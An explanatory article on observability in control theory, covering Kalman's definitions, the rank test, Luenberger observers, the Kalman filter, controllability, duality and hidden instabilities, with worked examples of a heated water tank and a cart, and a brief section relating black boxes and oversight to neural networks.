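# Observability of machines and the oversight of complex systems

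## States, outputs and black boxes

Observability comes from control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots, thermostats and the control systems of chemical plants. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from a record of its outputs. Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born American engineer and mathematician, defined the idea precisely in 1960. The word is now also used outside engineering, in debates about whether people can oversee automated cockpits, automated decisions about citizens, and language models.

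A small water tank has an electric heater and a thermometer on the front that shows the water's temperature, but no gauge for how much water it holds. The amount matters because the heater burns out if it runs dry. One reading of 40 °C doesn't show whether the tank is full or half empty, but a second reading after a minute of heating can. Warming a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so in one minute a 2.1-kilowatt heater warms ten litres by 3 degrees or five litres by 6. If the second reading is 46 °C, someone can work out without opening the tank that it holds five litres (ignoring the heat that the metal and the air take up). The central question of observability is how much people can learn about the inside of a machine from the outside in this way.

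### Systems and their states

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, defined a *system* as a list of variables chosen by an investigator, rather than as an object one can point at. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) gives the example of a real pendulum, which has a length and a position but also a temperature, chemical impurities and a surface film of moisture, and nobody studies all of these.

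People outside the system can change or measure some of those variables. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, the 1960 paper that introduced observability, Kalman calls the quantities that a controller can change *inputs*, such as a car's accelerator and steering wheel, an airplane's control surfaces or the heat that goes into a chemical reactor. The *outputs* are the quantities that someone can measure directly, such as the car's speed, the airplane's altitude or the colour of the reactor's product.

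Kalman defines the *state* of a system as the smallest collection of numbers that one must specify at a given moment to predict how the system will behave from then on. He calls it "the minimal 'record' of the past history needed to predict the future behaviour". The prediction takes future inputs as given. Once the state at noon is known, information about what happened before noon cannot improve the prediction.

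Ashby's pendulum shows what goes wrong when the list of variables is too short. The experimenter pulls a 40-centimetre pendulum 30° to one side, lets go and notes its position every quarter of a second: 30°, then 10°, then −24° on the far side. So it looks as if 10° leads to −24°. To check, he releases the pendulum from rest at 10°, and a quarter of a second later it stands at +3°. The same position led to different results because the pendulum was already moving when it passed 10° in the first run. Adding the angular velocity to the list solves the problem, whereas adding the mass of the bob does not. Position and velocity together make up the pendulum's state.

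For the water tank, the two numbers are temperature and volume, and the display shows only the temperature. To work out the volume, the person with the thermometer needed a *model* of the system, meaning the rules by which the state changes and produces outputs. Here the model is that the temperature rise in degrees equals the energy supplied in kilojoules divided by 4.2 times the number of litres. An error in the model leads to an error in the conclusion. If the heater has aged and delivers only half its rated 2.1 kilowatts, five litres will warm by 3 degrees in a minute. An observer who still assumes 2.1 kilowatts will conclude that the tank holds ten litres, even though both thermometer readings were correct.

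*Feedback* is an arrangement in which a system's output affects its own input. The usual example is a thermostat, which switches a heater off above a chosen temperature and on again below it. Ranulph Glanville, a professor of architecture and cybernetics, points out in *Second Order Cybernetics* that the influence runs both ways. The switch turns the heater on and off, but the heater's warmth also turns the switch on and off, and the steady temperature is a product of the whole loop. Feedback also changes what a display is useful for. A thermostat on the water tank will hold the thermometer near 60 °C whether the tank contains ten litres or five. But the heater will switch on and off more often when the tank is low, so somebody who wants to know the level can learn it by watching the heater instead of the thermometer.

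### From transfer functions to internal states

Engineers before 1960 mostly described systems from the outside. According to *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017), the theory of the time treated a system as an operation that turns an input signal into an output signal. It covered only systems that were linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, and whose rules stayed the same over time. It mostly dealt with systems that had one input and one output.

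The standard tool was the *transfer function*, a ratio of two polynomials that describes a system's whole operation in one formula. When a stable linear system receives a steady sine wave, its output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different height and a shift in time. The transfer function gives both changes for every frequency. For a chain of machines, the engineer multiplies the transfer functions together. If the first device halves a wave's height and the second cuts what it receives to a third, the pair reduces the height to a sixth. The same algebra let engineers analyse feedback loops.

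Kalman placed a set of internal variables between the input and the output. For a system that moves in discrete time steps, his description has two lines:

x(t+1) = F x(t) + G u(t)

y(t) = H x(t)

Here x is the list of state variables, u the inputs and y the outputs. F, G and H are matrices, or tables of numbers. F describes how the state would change without inputs, G how the inputs affect it, and H how the instrument readings depend on it. Engineers already knew that positions and velocities determine the future of a mechanical system, and that charges and currents do the same for a circuit, but according to Bernhard and Deschamps, they used the equations almost exclusively as a step towards the transfer function. Kalman made these equations the definition of the system. This extended the theory to machines with many inputs and outputs and to rules that change over time. It also suited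 the new digital computers, and the Apollo programme used it almost at once.

It also showed that systems with different internal workings can have the same outward behaviour, which the older description tends to hide. Bernhard and Deschamps give the trivial case, in which any system is given extra variables that never affect its output. No measurement of the output can distinguish the new version from the original.

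In Kalman's own, less obvious example, one input drives two identical parts, and the output is the sum of their two values. Each part has the transfer function 1/(s + 1), where s is the variable engineers use in such formulas. In the formula for the pair, the factor (s + 1) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. An engineer would normally cancel it, which makes the pair look like a single part. Kalman objects that the input can still steer the sum, but the description now omits the input's effect on another combination of the two values. Similarly, a person who sees only the output cannot tell values of 3 and 1 from values of 2 and 2. Both pairs add up to 4, and with no input all the values shrink at the same rate, so the two sums stay equal.

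### The black box

An engineer who writes down F, G and H knows, or assumes they know, how the system works. Cybernetics took up the case of the *black box*, a thing that its investigator knows only by what goes in and what comes out. Ashby imagines an engineer who must deduce what is inside a sealed box by applying any voltage or shock he likes to its input terminals and reading what he can from its output terminals. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and somebody had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby traces the problem to electrical engineering, while Glanville credits the concept to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell.

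Ashby's method is to vary the inputs, record the input and output at every step, and look for regularities. He works through a record of seventeen steps from a box with two input settings, α and β, and four possible readings, f, g, h and j. With the input at α, h is always followed by j, and j by f. With the input at β, f is always followed by h. Sorting the whole record this way gives a table that predicts the next reading from the present one, with one gap. Because g occurred only once, at the very start with the input at α, the investigator cannot tell what it leads to under β. Ashby calls such a state inaccessible, and one of his examples is an enemy mine that explodes while someone is examining it.

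Everything that can be learned in this way comes from rearranging the record, and Ashby insists that the record does not determine the wiring. For example, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown that indefinitely many different networks of contacts conduct only when two relays are both energised. Bernhard and Deschamps make the same point in algebra with their extra variables.

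However, a longer record can make up for a missing measurement. Ashby describes a calculator that prints a 1 or a 2 depending on how a spot on a magnetic tape is magnetised, which depends on whether the operator closed a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape can predict the number without any history, while one who cannot see it can predict the number just as well from a record of what the operator did, and will probably say that the machine has a memory. Ashby concludes that memory depends partly on the relation between a system and its observer. The second thermometer reading similarly made up for the missing gauge on the water tank.

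Ashby suggests that everything is a black box, even a bicycle, because the forces that hold its metal together are hidden and a child learns to ride without knowing about them. Glanville went further. In *Darkening the Black Box* (2009) he holds that nobody can open the box at all. An investigator can arrive at a description that works, but this shows that the description is viable, not that it is true, and even a long run of consistent behaviour does not guarantee that the consistency will continue. Nizami, in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, finds that in Glanville's early work the box and its observer gradually "whiten", or reveal, each other, and that only later did Glanville regard them as never fully whitenable.

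The warning about consistency is sound, and it applies to the tank because a model that fitted last year's heater may not fit this year's. The larger claim, that every box is black, is less useful to anyone who has to look after a machine, because the term then no longer distinguishes a sealed bomb-sight from a bicycle. Someone who looks at the magnetic tape can tell what the calculator will print, even if the physics of magnetism remains unexplained. Elkus (2020), in *All Boxes Are Black*, accepts Glanville's premise and concludes that the term does more harm than good, partly because it draws attention away from the people who choose what data a machine receives and what it connects to. The narrower sense used by Ashby's engineer, in which a machine can be a black box to one person and open to another, avoids most of these problems.

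### Neural networks in outline

A neural network is a large calculation made up of many small, similar ones, called units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. With inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and 1, the sum is 2.5, which this function leaves unchanged. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −1.5, and the function would replace it with 0. The function's output is the unit's *activation*, which becomes an input to other units. In ordinary use, the network recomputes its activations for each new input while its weights stay fixed.

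A program sets the network's weights during *training*. It runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this a great many times. A language model is a network trained to continue text. It works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next calculation.

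In control engineering, a model is a description of a system, whereas a language model is itself the system. Its inputs and outputs are tokens, its weights are part of the rule that connects them, and its activations are the values computed in between. Someone who holds the weights and runs the network can record every activation, so for that person it is not a black box in Ashby's sense. But there are enormous numbers of activations, and recording one is not enough to know what it represents. A member of the public who types a question and reads the answer is much closer to the position of the engineer with the sealed box.

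### Oversight

*Oversight* means noticing what a system does wrong and correcting it in time, and an overseer is a person or body with that duty. The definition includes "in time" because a correct diagnosis can come too late. Suppose an overseer checks the tank every fifteen minutes, and just after one check the thermostat sticks with the heater on and the water at 40 °C. If the tank holds ten litres, the water will be at 85 °C when she returns, and she can switch the heater off. If it holds five, the water will already have been boiling for five minutes. Whether she checks often enough therefore depends on the volume of water, which the display does not show.

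Ashby advises observers of very large systems to give up trying to know the whole and to look for partial knowledge that is sufficient for their practical purpose. The overseer needs to know only whether the tank holds enough water to last until her next visit. She also needs an input that works. If the fault that jammed the thermostat has also disabled the off switch, a perfect estimate of the water level will not help her stop the heater.

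## Observability as Kalman defined it

Kalman presented his paper on observability at the first congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, which met in Moscow in 1960. The kind of controller he was designing calculates each input from the machine's state, but instruments usually measure only part of that state. In an advance abstract, Kalman described the problem as controlling a machine when some state variables are unmeasured, the readings of the others are noisy, and random disturbances act on the machine.

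Kalman also had the larger aim of finding laws of control as general as the laws of communication Shannon had discovered, which hold for every kind of equipment. He asked how much information a controller needs, and which properties of a machine limit what a controller can do when nobody can alter the machine itself. Observability is one such property. It depends on how the machine works and what its instruments measure, so a better method of calculation cannot make up for a lack of observability.

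### The definition

Kalman defines observability for one *costate* at a time, his term for a linear function of the state. A costate is calculated by multiplying each state variable by a fixed number and adding the results. It is *observable* if the outputs over a finite stretch of time determine its exact value, whatever state the system started in. If every costate is observable, the system is *completely observable*, and someone can work out all the state variables from the outputs.

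For example, the state of a cart on a straight track consists of its position and its speed. The speed stays constant, and each step adds the speed to the position, so a cart at position 3 with speed 2 is at 5 after one step and at 7 after two. Position and speed are both costates, and so is position plus ten times speed, which is where the cart will be in ten steps.

Suppose the cart's only instrument is a speedometer. Speed is then observable, and so is the distance the cart will cover in ten steps, which is ten times the speed. Position is not observable, because a cart at 3 and a cart at 300 will always produce the same readings if they move at the same speed. When a state variable cannot be determined, Kalman writes, "this aspect of the plant's behaviour cannot be inferred from the measurements" (the plant is the machine under control). Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability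 and Observability*, gives the general reason, which is that outputs are many-to-one functions of the state.

In the lectures, Kalman also distinguishes *observability*, the ability to work out the state at the start of the record, from *constructibility*, the ability to work out the state at the end. If a cleaner wipes a whiteboard in a locked room every night, someone outside the door knows that the board is blank in the morning but cannot recover what was on it the day before. An accident investigator usually wants the earlier state, whereas an operator wants the present one. The distinction makes no difference for the cart, because its present state determines its previous one. If it is at 5 with speed 2, it must have come from 3.

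Kalman writes that the first deliberate attempts to make these ideas a subject of their own began in 1959, though scattered results existed before then. In *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, Gilbert (1963) credits Kalman with both concepts in the title and explains that engineers needed them because the literature contained wrong stability analyses and mistaken claims about which systems a controller could stabilise. Gilbert blames these errors on the limits of the transfer function.

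### The rank test

Kalman also supplied a test for observability. It uses a shorter version of the two equations in the previous section:

x(k+1) = A x(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here k counts the steps, and A and C are the matrices earlier called F and H. Bernhard and Deschamps note that nearly everyone now uses the newer letters. For the cart, A = [1 1; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows. The first row adds the speed to the old position to give the new position, and the second row leaves the speed unchanged. A sensor that measures position has C = [1 0].

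The equations leave out the input because a known input makes no difference to the test. If a motor raises the cart's speed from 2 to 3 during the first step, the position readings are 3, 5 and 8 instead of 3, 5 and 7. Someone who knows about the push can subtract its effect from the last reading and proceed as before, but someone who doesn't will draw the wrong conclusion from the 8.

Without a push, the readings 3 and 5 are enough to determine the state. The first reading is the position, 3. The second is the position plus the speed, so the speed is 2. In matrix form, the first reading is C x(0) and the second is CA x(0), where CA = [1 1]. Stacking C and CA gives [1 0; 1 1], the coefficient matrix of two equations in two unknowns.

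For a system with n state variables, the engineer continues the stack up to the power n−1:

[C; CA; CA²; …; CA^(n−1)]

The system is completely observable exactly when this matrix has rank n. The *rank* is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a sum of multiples of the others. For the position sensor, the matrix [1 0; 1 1] has rank 2, so the cart is completely observable. For the speedometer, C and CA are both [0 1], so the matrix [0 1; 0 1] has rank 1 because the second reading repeats the first.

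Rutgers University's *Controllability and Observability* explains why the test works in terms of linear equations. If the rank is n, the equations have only one solution, which is the starting state. If the rank is lower, some change to the starting state alters none of the readings, so nobody can distinguish the original state from the changed one. For the speedometer, one such change is to move the cart along the track by 1.

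Kalman's proof shows that waiting for more readings does not get round this. Suppose one row of the stack is a combination of the rows above it. Multiplying everything by A turns each row into the next one down, so the following row is also a combination of earlier rows, and so is every row after that. With a single sensor, once one reading fails to add a new equation, no later reading will add one. There can be at most n independent equations in n unknowns, so if n readings do not determine the state, no number of readings will. Kalman's Moscow version of the test counts the readings backwards from the present, and *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gives the forward version above.

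The test can fail for only part of the state. Suppose the cart's position sensor is always wrong by the same unknown amount. This offset is a third state variable, which never changes, and each reading is the position plus the offset. The stacked matrix is [1 0 1; 1 1 1; 1 2 1]. Its first and third columns are identical, so its rank is 2 instead of 3. The speed can still be calculated exactly, because the offset cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next. Position and offset appear only as a sum, so a longer record will not separate them, but a second position sensor with no offset would.

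The timing of the readings can also matter. For example, if a frictionless pendulum takes two seconds to swing out and back, position readings every 0.3 seconds are enough to work out its velocity. Readings every two seconds give the same number each time, so they can't show whether the pendulum has stopped at the end of its swing or is passing that point at speed. Readings every second are no better, since the number only changes sign. Kalman derived a rule about sampling intervals for controllability, and it applies to observability through a mathematical symmetry between the two.

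### Observers

Solving the stacked equations gives the state at one moment, but a controller needs it at every step. An *observer* provides a running estimate. In control engineering the word refers to a procedure, usually a computer program, and not to a person. The program runs a copy of the model alongside the machine. At each step it compares the actual reading with the one that the copy predicts, and uses the difference to correct the copy:

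x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + L [y(k) − C x̂(k)]

Here x̂ is the estimate, and L is a list of *gains*, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the estimate responds to the reading error. Without the correction, a copy that started at position 0 and speed 0 would stay there while the real cart rolled away.

With a position sensor and gains of 2 for position and 1 for speed, the observer finds the cart in two steps:

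| Step | True position and speed | Estimated position and speed | Reading minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 5, 2 | 6, 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 7, 2 | 7, 2 | 0 |

The first reading is 3 and the prediction is 0. The model moves (0, 0) to (0, 0), and the correction adds 2 × 3 to the position and 1 × 3 to the speed, which gives (6, 3). The next reading is 5, which is 1 less than the predicted 6. The model moves (6, 3) to (9, 3), and the correction subtracts 2 from the position and 1 from the speed. The result, (7, 2), exactly matches the true position and speed, and the estimate stays exact from then on.

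This works from any starting guess. Subtracting the observer's equation from the cart's shows that each step multiplies the error in the estimate by the matrix A − LC, which here is [−1 1; −1 1]. The square of this matrix is zero, so two steps remove any initial error. The Moscow paper contains a formula for the fastest possible observer, which finds the exact state from the fewest readings. For the cart, the formula gives the same gains, 2 and 1.

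Lower gains correct the estimate more slowly, but they are often a better choice because they pass on less of the sensor's noise. With gains of 1 and 0.25, an observer that starts from the same guess is still wrong by about 0.14 in position and 0.08 in speed after six steps. But if a reading is wrong by 0.1, this observer's next estimate moves by 0.1 in position and 0.025 in speed, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for the fast observer.

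Bernhard and Deschamps describe a theorem that if a system is completely observable, the designer can choose gains that make the error die away as fast as desired. No gains will do this for a cart with only a speedometer. Suppose both gains are 1 and the estimate again starts at (0, 0), with the cart at (3, 2). After one step, the estimated speed is correct, but the estimated position is 3 too low and stays so for as long as the observer runs.

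Kalman called his Moscow procedure an observing system. The word "observer" comes from David Luenberger, an American engineer, and engineers call an observer with fixed gains a *Luenberger observer*. The University of Illinois' *Observability and State Estimation* traces Luenberger's idea to a 1963 dissertation. Luenberger also made observers useful for control by proving that a linear controller can use the estimate as if it were the true state, and the estimation error will still die away at the rate set by the observer's gains.

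The *Kalman filter* is an observer for noisy systems. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) uses Luenberger's theory for systems without noise and Kalman's for systems with it. The filter sets its gains by comparing the uncertainty of the model's prediction with that of the sensor. Suppose the model predicts that the cart is at 7, with an average squared error of 4, and the sensor reads 10, with an average squared error of 1. The prediction is less reliable, so the filter moves the estimate most of the way towards the reading. The gain is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 9.4. Its average squared error is 0.8, smaller than that of the prediction or the reading.

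The filter also corrects the speed, although no instrument measures it. If the estimated speed was too low, the predicted position tends to be too low as well, so a position reading higher than predicted is evidence of a higher speed. The filter keeps a *covariance matrix*, a table of how uncertain each variable is and how the errors in different variables vary together. In *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, also from 1960, Kalman derived an equation that updates this table at each step, and the gains follow directly from it.

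Kalman borrowed part of his method from a filter that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had developed for anti-aircraft radar in the 1940s. The borrowed idea was to treat a noisy signal as the output of a linear system driven by random noise. Kalman once told either Bernhard or Deschamps that everybody knew Wiener had invented the Kalman filter. Today the Kalman filter runs in GPS receivers and many other devices. Software companies have sold it as a "software sensor" because it estimates quantities that no physical sensor measures.

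### Degrees of observability

The rank test determines only whether a system is observable. At the end of the Moscow paper, Kalman asked whether observability could instead be a numerical quantity, and suggested that the rate at which the readings convey information about the state might measure it. The cart shows why passing the rank test is not always enough.

If the cart's position is in metres, its speed is in metres per second and a reading is taken every hundredth of a second, the stacked matrix becomes [1 0; 1 0.01]. This still has rank 2, so the cart is still completely observable. But if each position reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres in either direction, the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres. Calculating the speed from consecutive readings means dividing that difference by 0.01 seconds, so the speed can be wrong by up to 20 metres per second,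 or 72 kilometres per hour. With two readings taken 1,000 steps apart, the difference is divided by 10 seconds, and the speed is wrong by at most 0.02 metres per second.

With the longer record, the calculation assumes that the cart keeps the same speed for all ten seconds. An overseer also has to wait ten seconds for the answer, which is too late if the cart will hit a wall in five.

The *observability Gramian* puts a number on the difference between the two cases. It is a matrix that adds up what N readings contribute:

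W = C′C + (CA)′(CA) + … + (CA^(N−1))′(CA^(N−1))

The prime mark swaps a matrix's rows and columns. If two possible starting states differ by d, then d′Wd is the sum of the squared differences between the readings they produce. If this sum is zero, the readings are identical and nobody can distinguish the states. If it is small compared with the noise, the states can be distinguished in theory but hardly in practice.

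For instance, suppose two carts start at the same place and one is faster by 1 metre per second. Their first readings are the same and their second readings differ by 0.01 metres, so the sum of the squared differences after two readings is 0.0001. After 1,001 readings, which take ten seconds, it is about 33,000. If the faster cart instead starts half a centimetre behind, it is half a centimetre ahead at the second reading. The sum after two readings is then only 0.00005, which makes the carts slightly harder to tell apart. Two readings from a sensor that can be wrong by ten centimetres will not reliably distinguish them.

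Engineers often summarise the Gramian by its smallest *eigenvalue*, which is the lowest value that d′Wd can take when d has length 1. It corresponds to the difference that is hardest to detect. For the cart it is about 0.00005 with two readings and about 245 with 1,001. Because the eigenvalue depends on the units, it is more useful for comparing sensors or lengths of record on one machine than for comparing different machines. Kalman had the continuous-time version of the Gramian, which has an integral in place of the sum, in 1963, but he used it to find the rank.

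### The known model

An engineer calculates the rank, the gains and the Gramian from A and C, assuming that A and C describe the machine correctly. As with the ageing heater in the water tank, a wrong model can make the estimate inaccurate even when the system passes the rank test.

Suppose the track slopes downhill, so that the cart gains 1 unit of speed at every step, while the observer's model assumes that the speed is constant. With gains of 2 and 1, the estimate settles at 1 unit behind the true position and 2 units below the true speed. Every reading is then 1 unit higher than the prediction, so an overseer who compares the two can tell that something is wrong. A sensor offset that the model leaves out gives no such warning. If the position sensor always reads 3 units too high, the observer settles on a position that is 3 units too high and then predicts every reading perfectly.

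Finding the right model can be harder than using it. In the discussion at the Moscow congress, the British delegate J. Bray said that for systems with 40 to 100 state variables, the difficulty lay in the experiments that determine the coefficients. For 100 variables, the matrix A alone has 10,000 entries. Bray added that experiment time on an expensive plant is precious, and that classical statistics gave too little guidance on how to use it. Kalman replied that these problems deserved serious attention.

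Such experiments can also miss part of a system. In his 1963 paper, Kalman considered someone who sends short pulses into a linear system at rest and records the outputs. This record identifies only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. An experimenter who pushed the cart and watched only its speedometer would get an accurate model of its speed, but the model would not include its position. To learn about the position, the experimenter would need another source, such as the design drawings or a look at the track.

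## Controllability, and how seeing differs from steering

In his Moscow paper, Kalman introduces controllability before observability and models the second definition on the first. A state is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs takes the system from that state to zero in finite time. If every state is controllable, the system is *completely controllable*. Zero stands for the condition the controller has to maintain, such as a cart at rest at the start of its track.

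### Steering the cart

Suppose the cart has a motor that changes its speed. In each step, the cart moves by its current speed, and then the motor adds a push to that speed. From position 3 with speed 2, pushes of −7 and 5 bring the cart to rest at 0. The first step takes it to position 5 and changes its speed to −5, and the second takes it to position 0 with speed 0. Pushes of 3 and −4 would instead take it to position 10 with speed 1. The cart can't stay in that state, because a speed of 1 carries it to position 11 in the next step, but controllability only requires that the state can be reached.

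Gilbert quotes a later version of Kalman's definition, in which inputs can take the system from any state to any other. The two versions agree for the cart but differ for a machine that loses its state by itself, such as the whiteboard that a cleaner wipes every night. The whiteboard becomes blank without any input, but somebody without a pen cannot make it show anything else. Kalman's paper excludes such machines by assuming that, without inputs, the present state determines the previous one.

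The test for controllability uses the equation with its input restored:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

Here u is the push, and B lists how much a push of 1 changes each state variable. For the motor, B = [0; 1]. A push in the last step changes the final state by B. A push one step earlier changes it by AB, which is [1; 1], because the extra speed has also had one step in which to move the cart. The engineer puts these columns side by side:

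[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B]

The system is completely controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n. For the motor, the matrix is [0 1; 1 1], which has rank 2. If the input instead slides the cart along the track without changing its speed, B and AB are both [1; 0], so the rank is 1 and sliding can't stop the cart. As with the readings in the observability test, once a step adds no new direction, no later step will.

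The idea of controllability came from *dead-beat* control, in which a controller that acts at regular intervals brings the error to exactly zero after a finite number of steps. Engineers knew by 1954 that this worked in the usual cases, but they had no rigorous proof. Kalman defined controllability as the condition under which it works.

Kalman also derived the rule that brings every state to zero in the fewest steps. For the cart, the push is minus the position minus twice the speed. At position 3 and speed 2 this gives −7, and at position 5 and speed −5 it gives 5, as above. The rule uses the position and the speed at every step, so a motor alone can't carry it out.

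### Duality

The push rule multiplies position by 1 and speed by 2, while the fastest observer for the cart had gains of 2 for position and 1 for speed. The same two numbers appear because of what Kalman calls the *principle of duality*. Every linear system has a *dual*, formed by swapping the rows and columns of A, B and C, then using the new C as the input matrix and the new B as the output matrix. (Kalman's version also reverses the direction of time.) A system is completely controllable exactly when its dual is completely observable, and the same holds with the two properties exchanged.

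The rank tests give a one-line proof. Transposing the observability matrix [C; CA; …] gives [C′, A′C′, …], the controllability matrix of the dual system, and transposing a matrix does not change its rank.

For the cart with a position sensor, A′ = [1 0; 1 1] and C′ = [1; 0]. In the dual, the input changes the first variable, and each step adds the first variable to the second. This is the same cart with its speed listed first and a motor that changes the speed. The dual of the cart with a speedometer is a cart that somebody slides along the track. The same calculation therefore shows that the position can't be determined from a speedometer and that sliding the cart can't change its speed.

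Because of duality, every theorem or computer program for one property also works for the other. Kalman discovered duality while studying Wiener's filtering problem, when he found that the best filter for a noisy signal is the dual of the best *regulator*, a controller that minimizes the total squared error. He also suspected that Shannon's concept of information has a dual, which would measure how much a controller can do through limited inputs, but he did not identify it in the paper.

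### Four carts

Duality connects a system with a different system. It does not make a controllable machine observable, as the four combinations of sensor and input show:

| | The motor changes the speed | Somebody slides the cart |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor reads position** | Controllable and observable | Observable only |
| **Sensor reads speed** | Controllable only | Neither |

The University of Washington's *Controllable and Observable Subspaces Kalman Canonical Decomposition* uses the cart with a motor and a speedometer as an example, with symbols instead of numbers. Pushes of −7 and 5 still bring this cart to rest at 0 if it starts at 3 with speed 2. If it starts at 300 with speed 2, the same pushes leave it at 297, and the speedometer gives the same readings. Some pushes would bring the cart to rest at 0 in either case, but the operator can't tell from the speedometer which ones to use.

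With a position sensor and no motor, the operator can work out that the cart's speed is 2 units per step. She can keep the cart in place by sliding it back 2 units every step, but its speed never changes, so she has to keep sliding it back indefinitely.

In the remaining cart, the operator can change the position but not the speed, and her only instrument is a speedometer, so nothing she does affects the readings. Someone who tested the cart by sliding it and watching the speedometer might conclude that the input was disconnected.

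### What inputs and outputs leave out

Kalman and Gilbert presented papers on the general case at the same symposium in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in November 1962, and published them in 1963. Kalman credits Gilbert's earlier work with helping to establish the result, now called the *Kalman decomposition*. It divides any linear system into at most four parts. Friedland's textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* describes each part as either "affected" or "unaffected" by the input and either "visible" or "invisible" in the output, the same four combinations as the carts. The variables in each part may be sums or differences of the original ones. An engineer can choose them in many ways, but the choice doesn't change how many variables each part has.

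Only the part of a machine that is both controllable and observable contributes to its transfer function. A pulse experiment identifies only this part, and Kalman proves that the record determines it uniquely, apart from the choice of variables. Two machines that share this part therefore respond identically from rest, whatever else they contain.

Kalman's pair of identical units in parallel is an example. In a version with discrete steps, each unit halves its value and then adds the input, and the output is the sum of the two values. If the units start at 3 and 1 and the input is always 1, they move to 2.5 and 1.5, then to 2.25 and 1.75, and the output is always 4. Units that start at 2 and 2 stay there and also give 4, as does a single unit that starts at 4 and adds twice the input. No input can make the outputs of the three machines differ, because an input raises both members of a pair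 equally and never affects the difference between them.

The pair becomes both controllable and observable if the second unit keeps only a quarter of its value at each step instead of half. With no input, a pair at 3 and 1 then gives a total of 1.75 at the next step, while a pair at 2 and 2 gives 1.5. Sending more of the input to one unit doesn't help if both units still keep half their values. If the first unit receives twice as much as the second, for example, the inputs cannot affect the first value minus twice the second.

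Kalman also gives a physical example, an electrical network whose coil and capacitor are chosen to balance each other. The inputs can change the sum of the magnetic flux in the coil and the charge on the capacitor (in suitable units), but the output shows their difference instead, which the inputs cannot change. If the network starts at rest, the current is proportional to the voltage, so from its terminals the network looks like an ordinary resistor.

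Engineers who worked from transfer functions could easily miss internal variables in this way. Gilbert gives a set of transfer functions for two inputs and two outputs that seems at first to describe a machine with two state variables. Any machine with those transfer functions needs at least three, and Gilbert also draws one with five. According to Gilbert, most of the faulty stability analyses in the literature had gone unnoticed because the analysts had counted too few variables.

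Gilbert proves that two systems can each be controllable and observable while a chain made from them is not, so testing components separately is not enough. Suppose a counter shows its running total, and a second device reports how much its input has changed since the last step. Each is observable by itself. When the counter feeds the second device, the combined machine shows only the changes, and nobody can work out the total from those.

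### Hidden growth

The hidden difference in Kalman's pair shrinks by half at every step, so it soon stops mattering. Suppose instead that each unit's value grows by half at every step, so the difference does too. If the units start at 0.0005 and −0.0005, the difference is 0.001 and the output is 0. The difference grows to about 0.06 after ten steps, 3.3 after twenty, and 192 after thirty, when one unit is near 96 and the other near −96, but the output stays at 0 throughout.

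A controller that watches the output can appear to work perfectly. Suppose it subtracts three-quarters of the output from each unit's next value. If a disturbance raises the output to 4, the output would otherwise grow to 6 at the next step. The controller subtracts 3 from each unit, which returns the output to 0 in one step but leaves the difference between the units growing as before.

No controller that acts only on the readings can prevent this, whether it is a simple formula, an elaborate program or a person at a control panel. If one copy of the machine starts with both units at 0 and another starts with its units at 0.0005 and −0.0005, both give the same readings, so the controller sends both the same inputs. Those inputs change both copies equally, so the gap between the copies still grows by half at every step, and at most one copy can stay near zero.

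This strict form of the claim that a loss of observability matters depends on the hidden quantity growing and on the controller having no other source of information. In a real machine, the growth eventually has effects that the linear model omits. Kalman describes this for analog computers, which represent each variable by a voltage. If a computer contains an unstable part that does not affect the output, electrical noise disturbs that part slightly and the disturbance grows. Nobody notices until the voltages exceed the range in which the circuits work properly, and then the computer stops functioning. Gilbert calls such cases "hidden instabilities" and warns that they can physically damage the system.

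The transfer function does not reveal the problem either. Kalman constructs a system with three state variables, in which one part grows by a factor of about 7.4 per unit of time. The factor (s − 2), which represents this growth, appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the transfer function. Cancelling it leaves the formula for a stable system with two variables. Some design methods of the time deliberately produced such cancellations to remove unwanted behaviour. Kalman objects that they only disconnect the behaviour from the output, without controlling it any better.

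### Detectability and stabilisability

Two weaker properties distinguish harmless hidden parts from dangerous ones. Lehigh University's *State Space Control* defines a system as *detectable* if its unobservable part is stable, and as *stabilisable* if its uncontrollable part is stable. Stable here means that the part dies away by itself, so a designer can often ignore it. Kalman's original pair is neither observable nor controllable, but is both detectable and stabilisable. The growing pair has none of the four properties.

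The cart with only a speedometer is not detectable, because an error in its estimated position neither grows nor shrinks. *Input-Output Behavior*, lecture notes from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, states that an observer can be given gains that make the estimation error die away if and only if the system is detectable. The practical harm is limited for this cart, since a motor can still bring it to rest, but the operator will not know where it has stopped.

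According to a theorem in Texas A&M University's *State Feedback and Observers II*, a controller that works from the outputs can stabilise a linear system if and only if the system is both stabilisable and detectable. The theorem concerns *internal stability*, in which every state variable returns to zero. *External stability* requires only the outputs to return to zero. With its controller, the growing pair is externally stable but internally unstable.

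Kalman's 1960 theorem was stricter, requiring both complete controllability and complete observability, because Kalman allowed the designer to give later errors more weight, by any factor per step. If a hidden value halves at every step, its square falls to a quarter. But if the weight grows fivefold per step, each weighted square is larger than the last, and their total has no limit. The later theorem requires only that the errors eventually disappear.

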